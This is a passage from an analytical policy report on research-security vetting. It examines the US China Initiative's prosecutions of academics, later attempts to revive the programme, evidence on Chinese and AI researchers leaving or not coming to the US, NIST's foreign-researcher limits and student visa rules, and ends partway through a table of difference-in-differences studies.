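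Universities could also lose income if China retaliated. Fees from Chinese students provided about 10% of the Russell Group's revenue in 2023–24, and 16% at the ten universities of New South Wales. The RUSI commentary proposes that governments compensate universities for sudden losses, provided that they diversify their income and check their partners properly. This is harder to justify than paying for the checks, because compensation would go mainly to the universities that had chosen to depend most on Chinese fees, although the conditions would limit that. But leaving universities exposed is also a security risk, since funding problems could push them closer to China. MPs and research managers called for more resources in Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026).

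ATAS also burdens applicants. It charges no fee, but a late decision can mean losing a scholarship or a job. Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* reports that one university had 89 students still awaiting clearance in mid-October 2022, after term had begun. A fund for universities would not help applicants unless some of the money went to the officials who make the decisions.

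| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides, and when | Is AI named? | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: ATAS | Nationality and subject | FCDO, before the visa or the start of work; 98% within 30 working days, a few take months | Yes, among subjects that can need clearance | Appeal by email to the ATAS team |
| Canada: research funding policy | Current tie to a listed institution, in a listed field | Federal funding agencies, at the grant application | Yes | End the tie and reapply |
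| Australia: export law | Controlled technology reaching a foreign person | Defence department, before the transfer | Not as a field | Internal review, then a tribunal |
| Australia: research grants | Security, defence or international relations | Education minister, after the proposal is complete | No, any field | Minister informs Parliament |
| EU: 2024 recommendation | Risk of the project or partner | Universities and funders, under national policies | Yes, in the Commission's 2023 list | Depends on the country |
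| Netherlands: 2025 draft bill | Access to a designated technology | Government, before access | Depends on the designated list | Ordinary administrative appeal |

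## What did the China Initiative do?

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It began as a campaign against the theft of trade secrets but became best known for putting professors on trial over their disclosures on grant forms. Researchers who hide a foreign post from a funder usually risk losing a grant or a job, but under the initiative the department also sought to prosecute them. In debates about vetting, some people still cite the programme as a warning, while others want to bring it back.

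### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Department of Justice launched the programme on 1 November 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*) and published ten goals for it (Department of Justice, 2021). Most concerned companies, foreign investment, supply chains and covert political influence, and none mentioned grant applications. One called for an enforcement strategy against "non-traditional collectors", people who gather technology for a foreign state but are not professional spies, and gave university researchers as an example.

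The US Justice Department justified its focus on China by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. These figures count only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they depend partly on where investigators were already looking. They also don't cover undisclosed research funding.

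Professors came within reach because of what each offence requires prosecutors to prove.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Example from the department's list |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage or trade secret theft | The defendant stole a trade secret; for espionage, also that the defendant meant or knew it would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | A Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, convicted in November 2021 |
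| Export violation | The defendant knowingly sent controlled goods or technology abroad without a licence | A man sentenced to two years over $100,000 of goods for a Chinese military university |
| False statement or grant fraud | The defendant knowingly deceived an agency about something material, meaning something that could affect its decision | An Ohio State University professor sentenced to 37 months |

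A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. University research intended for publication seldom qualifies, and the fundamental research exclusion keeps most of it out of export law too. An investigator who suspected a professor of helping China would therefore often have had only the forms listing the professor's other jobs and funding to build a case on. A false answer on those forms could support a charge of making a false statement, punishable by up to five years in prison. If the professor had applied for the grant electronically, prosecutors could add wire fraud, punishable by up to 20 years.

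### How many cases there were

The department never published an official total or a definition of what made a case part of the programme. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, a web page by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, reports 71 prosecutions on the department's list of June 2021. The group's own list has 24 scientists in 23 cases, including some cases that the department had not listed but the group believed were part of the programme.

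The fullest tally of China Initiative cases, a database MIT Technology Review published in December 2021, lists 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by then. This low share is weak evidence that the cases lacked merit, because many defendants were hackers or officials living in China, where American courts could not try them.

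The totals differ for several reasons. One case can have many defendants, such as the eight people charged together with harassing Chinese exiles. The department's list also includes items that are not prosecutions, such as a recommendation about an undersea cable and a civil settlement with a medical research institute. It also includes the case of Hao Zhang, whom prosecutors indicted in 2015, three years before the programme began, and whom a judge convicted of economic espionage in 2020.

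MIT Technology Review reported that the department removed 39 defendants from the list two days after the magazine asked for comment. The November 2021 version has no entry for Anming Hu, a Tennessee professor whom a judge had acquitted two months earlier, so a success rate calculated from that version would leave out one of the programme's best-known failures.

Asia Times describes a Chinese state television commentary that gave much larger numbers, alleging that 103 researchers' careers had been derailed and at least 246 people affected. Those figures match a count of administrative inquiries by the National Institutes of Health, which were separate from the prosecutions.

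### What prosecutors charged academics with

MIT Technology Review classed 23 of the 77 cases as "research integrity" cases, mostly about undisclosed ties to China. Only 19 of the 77 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law on stealing trade secrets. Research integrity cases rose from none of those announced in 2018 to 16 of the 31 announced in 2020.

The department's own list shows the same pattern among professors. Its entries from late November 2019 to November 2021 include nine people who had been professors at American universities. Prosecutors charged all nine with fraud, false statements or tax offences, and none with economic espionage, stealing trade secrets or breaking export law.

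There were exceptions outside that group. In 2019 a jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, a businessman and adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, of illegally exporting semiconductor chips with military uses. In Ohio, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its research on treating childhood diseases and received prison sentences of 30 and 33 months. Theirs is probably the clearest case of stolen research on the list. Prosecutors could bring a trade secret charge because the hospital laboratory's methods had commercial value.

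The programme came closest to university AI research in a set of visa cases. In 2020 prosecutors charged several visiting researchers with hiding ties to the Chinese military on their visa applications. One of them, Kaikai Zhao, was a doctoral student in machine learning at Indiana University. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Zhao and four others in July 2021, days before one of the five was due to stand trial. The charge against Zhao concerned an answer on his visa application, so a conviction would not have established that he had taken anything from the laboratory.

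### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studies how heat moves through very small structures. In January 2021 federal agents arrested him, and a grand jury indicted him on charges of failing to tell the Energy Department about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese organisations when he applied for a grant. He also faced charges over a foreign bank account and a tax return. Prosecutors publicised funding of millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT replied that the money came from an agreement with MIT and was not Chen's.

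A year later, on 20 January 2022, prosecutors dropped all the charges, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Energy Department officials had told them that the application had not required Chen to disclose the ties, and that the department would have given him the grant anyway.

The case against Chen failed because the agency he was accused of deceiving had not asked for the information he left out. The omission also wasn't material, since the information would not have changed any decision by the agency. Prosecutors could have learned both facts before the arrest by asking the agency.

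### Anming Hu

Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, also held a part-time post at the Beijing University of Technology. The FBI investigated him as a possible spy and followed him for well over a year, but found no espionage. In February 2020 prosecutors instead charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, alleging that he had worked on NASA projects without properly disclosing the Beijing post. The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's work with China, was central to their case.

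At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information about Hu during the investigation. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu of all charges before prosecutors could try him again. Varlan found insufficient evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university's own guidance had suggested that the restriction did not apply to its staff.

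Hu's forms, unlike Chen's, omitted something that mattered to his university and might have mattered to NASA. But an incomplete form isn't a crime unless the person intended to deceive, and a researcher whose employer misreads a rule will probably misread it too. A funder could have asked Hu to correct the form and, if necessary, taken him off the project. Because of the prosecution, he lost his job for about two years.

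### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, then head of Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with the Wuhan University of Technology under China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruited leading scientists from abroad. The contract promised him up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. When Pentagon investigators asked him about the programme in 2018, he denied having been invited to take part. Harvard later gave the National Institutes of Health false information based on what he had told the university.

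In December 2021 a jury convicted him of two counts of making false statements and four tax and bank-reporting offences. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and about $34,000 in restitution. He later moved to a research post in Shenzhen.

Lieber's case is the programme's best evidence that disclosure offences can be serious. Officials asked him directly about a large paid contract, and he lied. But prosecutors never accused him of passing secrets to Wuhan, and his research was the kind scientists publish. The verdict established that he deceived his funders, but not whether China gained anything it could not have read in his papers.

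After the programme ended, judges continued to demand proof that an omission mattered. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in April 2022 for hiding a position in China. The trial judge threw out three of the four counts. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because the false statement could not have affected any funding decision.

### Why the department ended it

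Matthew Olsen became head of the department's National Security Division in late 2021 and soon ordered a review. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* on 23 February 2022, he called the programme "not the right approach" and replaced it with a strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Olsen, 2022).

Olsen said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the prosecutors' work, and he did not concede that they had been biased. But he said that grouping cases under the China label had contributed to a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and he acknowledged complaints that the grant fraud cases were frightening scientists. The review covered whether the programme still suited the department's needs, and Olsen presented no audit of past cases. His account is therefore weak evidence on whether the department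 had treated Chinese and other suspects alike, though it is good evidence of why the department changed course.

Under the new rules, Olsen's division would actively supervise academic cases. Before deciding whether to prosecute, it would consider materiality, the evidence of intent and the connection to national or economic security. Civil or administrative penalties might be enough. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an old form and settled matters with the funder would have a good argument against criminal charges.

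If these tests had been in place earlier, they would probably have stopped the Chen case for lack of materiality and the Hu case for lack of intent. Lieber might still have faced trial, but prosecutors would have had to explain how his contract affected national security.

### The case for and against the prosecutions

Supporters argued that the threat was large and that someone had to confront it. In the department's review of 2020, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case "nearly every 10 hours". That figure measures the bureau's activity, and an opened case may end with no finding. The undisclosed contracts that the programme proved support the argument better. Besides Lieber's case, a former West Virginia University professor admitted defrauding the university over a Thousand Talents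 contract. The Ohio State immunology professor had to repay the National Institutes of Health more than $3.4 million.

The prosecutions very likely deterred others from hiding such contracts, since few professors would have missed the news of Lieber's arrest. The size of this effect is unknown because there is no count of hidden contracts before and after. The arrests also gave researchers reason to give up lawful collaborations, so if the number of contracts fell, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop came from each effect.

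Defenders can also point to the disclosure rules that followed. The funders' common forms make omissions harder for researchers to excuse and for prosecutors to misread. The failed cases made the need for clearer forms obvious, but agencies could have rewritten their forms without arresting anyone, so the new rules are a poor argument for having brought those cases.

The main criticism concerned ethnicity. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the individuals charged were of Chinese heritage. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that officials had subjected people with ties to China to "disproportionate scrutiny, extreme charging decisions, and novel prosecution theories". They described five scientists of Asian heritage who they thought had been charged on faulty grounds.

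The 88% figure isn't enough to settle the matter, because a programme aimed at the Chinese government would be expected to find many suspects of Chinese heritage. Beijing's recruiters court scientists abroad who share a language and family ties with China. It would be more useful to know whether prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against people of Chinese heritage. The collapsed cases suggest that they sometimes did, and the FBI's conduct towards Hu is hard to explain any other way. But to measure the difference, outsiders would need the files of suspects the department chose not to charge, including those with no Chinese heritage.

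Some supporters thought the department had given in to pressure. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, noted that the closure followed demands from "left-leaning" advocacy groups and a "drumbeat" of critical press coverage. The demands and the coverage had both grown by then, but so had the number of failed cases. Olsen's tests address the weaknesses that judges and prosecutors had found.

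A year after the programme ended, the law firm Dechert concluded in *Reports of the China Initiative’s “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the Justice Department was still pursuing economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China, though it had dropped the name and some of the more technical cases that had attracted criticism. This weakens the argument that the department needed a separate programme to prosecute spies.

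### Attempts to revive it

Republicans in Congress have tried to restore the programme through spending bills and ordinary legislation. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the department to revive the initiative (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). That committee report called the closure "deeply irresponsible" and repeated the 80% and 60% figures from 2018.

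Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, objected to language reviving the China Initiative in a letter that colleagues also signed. They argued that the Justice Department had kept pursuing Chinese espionage without the programme, and pointed out that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the previous two years. Congress rejected the revival again in January 2026. Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* credits that outcome to a campaign by Asian American groups and more than 1,000 academics and their allies.

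The separate bill is still pending. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, after its sponsor, Lance Gooden, argued in the Congressional Record (2024) that closing the programme had left the country without a dedicated approach to economic espionage. *Gooden Bill Targeting CCP Espionage, IP Theft Advances to House Floor*, from Gooden's office, reports that the House Judiciary Committee approved the current version by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026. The committee sent it to the full House in June, but by early December there was no sign of a floor vote. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

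US Congress' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would create a "CCP Initiative" for six years, with its own resources. Its priorities are trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. The bill doesn't mention grant fraud, but neither did the China Initiative's 2018 goals. Like those goals, it asks for an enforcement strategy against "nontraditional collectors" in universities. The 2018 goal concerned researchers "being coopted" into transferring technology. The bill drops that phrase and covers transfers to anyone based in China that are "contrary to United States interests", which could describe a good deal of lawful collaboration.

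The bill creates no new crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent and materiality in a disclosure case. The bill would not require them to apply Olsen's third test, a connection to national or economic security. The department would have to report to Congress every year on the programme's progress and on China's use of AI to steal secrets, but not on how many cases had failed or how the programme had affected research.

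John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced a different bill in July 2026. It would treat every company based in a foreign adversary country as an arm of that country's government, so prosecutors would no longer have to prove state control in economic espionage cases. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026) quotes him as saying that China has "no private companies". The bill would not have affected the cases against Chen, Hu or Lieber, because prosecutors did not accuse any of them of stealing a trade secret.

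The department can investigate more professors without a new law. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). He described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border, though most had not led to charges. Fisher sees only the people who hire a lawyer, and he has a stake in the subject. But a count of prosecutions like MIT Technology Review's would miss most of what he described, because it leaves out investigations that end without charges.

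## Did researchers leave, or stop coming?

The China Initiative led to charges against only about two dozen academics. If it changed where other scientists worked, it did so mostly through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment. A frightened professor might take a job in Shanghai or stop applying for federal grants, and a student in Beijing might choose a doctorate at home. Researchers who left are easier to study than those who never came, because they have usually published under an American address.

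### Tracking scientists by their addresses

The best-known study of departures is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), by Xie, Lin and colleagues at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. It counted moves from the United States to China. The 2023 version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also gave totals for moves to all countries.

They searched a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames, and kept those whose first paper listed an American institution. They counted someone as having left for China once the person's papers listed a Chinese institution and no longer listed an American one, and dated the move by the first paper after the last one with an American address.

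Surnames can't distinguish a Chinese citizen from a third-generation American, and the method misses people who changed their names on marriage. It may also count some people who never moved, because a scientist who already worked mostly in China and gave up a second post in America would look the same in the data as one who had emigrated. The number of researchers with posts in both countries had fallen sharply by 2021, so such cases could have inflated the later figures.

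*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the published results, which show that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and the brief reports a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%, which works out at about 430 people in 2010 and 1,760 in 2021. Departures to other countries rose from about 470 to about 860.

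### Why the press gave different percentages

News reports of the same research give several other figures. The Washington Times (2022) reported a 40% increase. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *US-China Tensions Fuel Outflow of Chinese Scientists From US Universities*, gave 22%, and China Daily reported a fivefold rise. The figures differ mostly because they cover different moves and different years.

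| Reported rise | Moves counted | Years compared |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | To all countries | "The last three years" with an unstated earlier period |
| 40% | To China only | 2021 with 2018 |
| 22% | To China only | 2021 with 2020 |
| Fivefold | To China only, for junior and experienced scientists | 2021 with the average for 2005–2010 (China Daily wrote 2010) |

The 75% figure is the hardest to interpret. Chemistry World quotes the researchers as describing a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years, without a clear baseline. The total of 19,955 fits better if they compared the annual average for 2019–2021, about 2,450, with the average for the nine years before, about 1,400. The baseline probably isn't 2018, because that would mean about 1,500 people left that year, and a steady rise between the known years would then give a total of only roughly 17,500.

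If departures were already rising steadily, much of the 75% increase would have appeared without the China Initiative. If they had grown by the same number every year, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, the average for the last three years would still have been about 61% higher than the average for the previous nine.

### What the counts cannot separate

The 2022 version's yearly table shows a strong earlier trend in moves to China, with growth of 46% from 2012 to 2015, 49% from 2015 to 2018, and 40% from 2018 to 2021. Xie and colleagues write that the trend sped up after 2018. The number of people moving did rise by more in those three years than in the previous three (428 compared with 347), but the growth rate fell.

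Almost two-thirds of the increase after 2018 came in 2021. By then the pandemic had disrupted travel, laboratory work and hiring for more than a year, so some of the people who moved in 2021 may have planned to go earlier. The data also end in 2021, so a few of those who seemed to have left may have published from an American address again in 2022.

China was meanwhile offering scientists more money, prestige and capable colleagues, and it is hard to separate the effect of these offers from that of fear. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who directed a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China. Chinese social media users widely shared an article thanking Donald Trump for sending such people home. But Zhu became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a job that might have attracted him anyway.

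Recruitment by China can't directly explain why departures to other countries nearly doubled. Growth in the number of Chinese-origin scientists in America might explain it, because the study counts departures without calculating the share of scientists who left. The study also has no comparison group, such as scientists of Indian descent, who lived through the same pandemic but were not targeted by the same investigations.

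Differences between fields provide a little more evidence. The investigations concentrated on grants from the National Institutes of Health, so fear should have affected life scientists most. But their moves to China rose by only 22% between 2018 and 2021, compared with 52% in engineering and computer science. However, moves by experienced life scientists accelerated after 2019, while those by junior ones slowed. Senior scientists hold most of the grants, so this pattern suggests that the investigations mattered, but the pandemic could also have affected junior and senior scientists differently.

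### What scientists said about leaving

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The survey was for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Sixty-one percent of respondents had thought about leaving the country. Forty-five percent of those who had held federal grants, or 34% of the whole sample, had considered avoiding them. Xie and colleagues asked only whether respondents had considered this, though some accounts reported it as a decision to stop applying.

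The researchers reported that 72% did not feel safe as academics in the United States, but this figure combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

The reasons people gave are more useful for judging vetting. Of the 445 who were thinking of avoiding grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. The fear about forms was understandable after the Chen and Hu cases. Clearer forms might reduce it. Funders have since introduced common forms, but the survey was done too early to test whether they helped.

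About 42% of respondents had received questions from their university about their disclosures in the previous two years. After the researchers adjusted for fear, rank, field and other characteristics, these respondents were no more likely than others to consider leaving or avoiding grants. This is mildly reassuring about routine checks, but adjusting for fear could hide harm, because an inquiry might push someone towards leaving by making them afraid. Engineering and computer science faculty were more likely to consider avoiding grants than mathematicians and physical scientists were, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for fear.

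The sample was not random. Professional and alumni associations passed the invitation to their members, and the response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt affected were more likely to reply, and that respondents knew the purpose of the survey, so the results probably exaggerate the harm. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of the sample but only 18% of a comparable group in a large government survey. A University of Michigan team that surveyed faculty at five universities in 2021, with a 32% response rate, got lower figures. It found that 28% had considered avoiding federal grants. It also found that 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with almost half in the later survey by Xie and colleagues.

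Respondents also had worries beyond research security. While 67% cited government investigations as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many (65%) cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which ending every check on researchers would not have stopped.

Figures on actual grant applications are scarce. Applications to the NSF by Asian American scientists fell by 28% between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% overall. The gap is consistent with the survey, but most of that period came before the China Initiative.

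### The AI researchers who stayed

Evidence on AI researchers looks quite different. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to a sample of 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looked up where those 100 people were in late 2025.

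They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries. This resembles the pattern before the China Initiative. According to Asia Times, a Georgetown University centre found that about 90% of the Chinese nationals who completed American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017.

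With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The sample also starts in 2019, so it misses anyone who left during the programme's first months. The ten who went to China included some very influential people, including Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

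Of the 87 researchers who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities to industry since 2019. The result is therefore less reassuring for universities than for the country, because a university centre has to replace a researcher who leaves for Google just as it would one who leaves for Peking University.

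Departures can rise sharply even when most researchers stay. If 2% of researchers leave each year, about 89% remain after six years. If the annual rate is 75% higher, at 3.5%, about 81% remain. Both figures fall within the Carnegie sample's margin of error, so its result is consistent with a rise as large as the one reported for scientists in general. But it does show that the top AI researchers already in America didn't leave en masse.

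That was the position in late 2025, less than a year into President Trump's second term. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University in China, argues in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that the administration's science policy has since "accelerated the exodus". Zhou may be right, but a new count of addresses would be better evidence.

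### The researchers who may not have come

Sheehan and Zhuang were less confident about new arrivals. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were studying or working in the United States and 37% were in China. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), Sheehan and Zhuang's colleagues Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that 69% of the authors with a first degree from China now worked in China, up from 57% in 2022 (*美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026).

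The share of the world's top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6% between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

Researchers with a first degree from China who worked outside the country made up about 18% of the authors sampled in both 2019 and 2025. In 2019, 29% of the sample had a Chinese first degree, and 63% of that group worked outside China. By 2025 almost 60% had a Chinese first degree, and 31% of them worked outside China. China's growing share came mainly from people who had both studied and worked there. The fall from 63% to 31% could therefore mean that China produced many more researchers, not that they stopped coming to America.

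This calculation is rough. The 2019 sample was much smaller, and The Economist's separate count puts the Chinese-educated share in 2025 at 51%, which would lower the last figure to 16%. The calculation also combines people who emigrated twenty years ago with people who arrived last autumn, so new arrivals could have fallen while the total did not.

Direct evidence suggests that entry has fallen. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, estimated that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as tensions between the two countries rose. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. The study of departures lacks that comparison. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, Stanford's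 2026 report on AI also found a sharp slowdown in the number of tech experts moving to the United States. That slowdown isn't specific to Chinese researchers, so checks aimed at China probably don't fully explain it.

Many researchers could have stayed in America while fewer new ones arrived. A tenured professor with a mortgage and children at school gives up far more by leaving America than a 22-year-old in China gives up by staying there for a doctorate, now that students can do leading AI research in China. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on the main papers of the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that over half had never held a job or university place outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, but this is weak evidence about Chinese students in general, because those who settled in the United States would seldom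 appear on a DeepSeek paper.

China has been less successful at attracting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). If America is losing ground, it is mostly losing people who would otherwise have come from China. Centres can't easily notice this loss because those people never apply.

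### The three-year limit at NIST

Most of this evidence concerns pressure on Chinese scientists. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, appeared to adopt a limit for foreigners of every nationality. According to the local news site Boulder Reporting Lab, managers told staff that foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year agreements for access to NIST's laboratories, with a possible third year. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each agreement personally. Before recruiting a foreigner, laboratory leaders would also have to show that no qualified American was available.

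The same limit applied to Canadians and Iranians, but officials planned to review people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, by 31 March, and people from the closest allies by the end of the year. Scientists understood that the limit, unlike export law, covered green-card holders, and that time already spent at NIST would count towards it, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026).

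A science doctorate usually takes five to seven years, so a three-year limit would have excluded nearly all foreign doctoral students. A government official put the number of international guest researchers at about 500, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. The University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Maryland together had 33 international students working at NIST.

JILA, a physics institute that NIST runs jointly with the University of Colorado Boulder, is similar in structure to a government centre hosted by a university. The university employs many of the students and postdocs who do research at NIST, often with NIST's money, but the agency controls access to its laboratories. The university's spokesperson said it had received no notice of any change. But a physics professor there told Physics Today that the campus was already looking for other laboratories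 for the students, and for money to cover their rent and food. Maya Miklos, an American doctoral student at JILA, said that people were leaving and that it would become harder to recruit even US citizens. Neither news outlet reported how many people had left JILA.

NIST said it wanted to make sure that its foreign researchers served its mission and that it was "minimizing risk to the nation". Rich McCormick, a Republican member of the House science committee, had argued weeks earlier that America risked "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then went home. At the same hearing, James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's physics laboratory, said there weren't enough people, domestic or foreign, to fill the jobs in quantum science. He confirmed the new limit to his staff in February.

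Two Democrats on the committee wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February to ask whether the policy existed and whether researchers could appeal (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They argued that the rumoured limits went far beyond a 2023 GAO report, which had focused on better disclosure and training. They also warned that visitors might leave before anyone forced them out. NIST did not reply by their deadline.

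On 6 March Burkhardt emailed staff that there was "no explicit ban" on foreign researchers from any country and no "mandated time limit or cap". It was the first written message researchers had received about the policy. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored the ones it had already cut, and that some foreign researchers were still leaving as soon as they could. Icarus Quantum, a quantum technology company, announced that it would leave Colorado because it needed to look elsewhere for laboratory facilities.

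The episode isolates the effect of a policy better than the national counts do, because it happened within weeks and neither the pandemic nor Chinese recruitment can explain it. But the evidence is thinner, consisting mainly of anonymous accounts from people who opposed the limit. A new $100,000 fee on some employers' visa applications was also making other American jobs harder to get at the same time. The accounts agree that the uncertainty itself drove people to look elsewhere. A student can't plan a six-year experiment around a rule that nobody will put in writing, and a later denial doesn't help much if her access still ends on 31 March.

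### The end of open-ended student stays

A nationwide rule also limits how long foreign students can stay. The Department of Homeland Security published it in July 2026 to admit student and exchange visa holders for the length of their programme, up to four years, starting on 15 September. Previously they could stay as long as they remained students. Under the rule, those who need longer must apply to the immigration service for an extension, or leave and get a new visa. Graduate students also can't change programmes, according to AIP.

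The department's reasons concern immigration more than research secrets. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said thousands of people had abused the old system by enrolling in one course after another to avoid going home. The department also wanted to take back decisions it had left to university officials. It described the four-year limit as a "law enforcement and screening tool" for checking academic progress, and denied that it meant to make students finish within four years.

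Hardly any doctoral students could finish within four years. The median research doctorate in the United States takes 5.7 years, and about 97% of international students in physics and astronomy take more than four. These students would therefore routinely need an extension, and an official with no part in judging their research would decide whether to grant it. Universities warned that this would deter applicants.

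The limit is a poorly targeted security measure because it depends on how long a degree takes, not on what the student is working on or who else is paying them. It lets the government review students again in their fourth year, when they already know most of their laboratory's unpublished work. The department could reduce the damage by approving extensions quickly whenever a supervisor confirms normal progress. Most students who arrived in autumn 2026 would reach the limit in 2030, but people deciding whether to apply for 2027 have to guess now how officials will treat them.

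## Did international collaboration and research output fall?

Scientists who stayed in the United States may still have dropped foreign partners, lost grants or published less. Raw totals can't show whether security measures were the cause, because the pandemic and the growth of Chinese science also affected research in the same period. Most of the careful studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which requires a similar group that the measures did not affect.

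### How the method works

In an invented example, American professors who work with colleagues in China published 10 papers each a year before a new set of background checks and 11 a year afterwards. Over the same years, a similar group whose foreign colleagues are all in Europe went from 8 papers each to 10. Without the checks, the first group would presumably also have gained two papers each and reached 12. The estimated effect of the checks is therefore a loss of one paper per professor a year, even though the group's output rose.

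One could also assume that both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. The comparison group grew by 25%, so the first group would have reached 12.5 papers, and the loss would be 1.5 papers, or 12%.

Either way, the estimate is reliable only if the groups would have changed alike without the checks. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups changed alike in earlier years. They also have to consider other events that affected only one group. If China closed its borders in the year the checks began, the professors with Chinese colleagues would lose papers for that reason too, and the estimate would include the loss.

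Four teams have applied the method to US-China tensions. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers American life scientists, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers research funding. Flynn and colleagues, whose estimate of doctoral enrolment appeared above, also measured citations and output. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China.

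| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Period | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with a past co-author in China | 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere | 2015–2021 | 2.1% fewer life-science papers; 10.5% fewer citations to all papers |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere | Before and after 2019 | 17.5% less federal funding a year |
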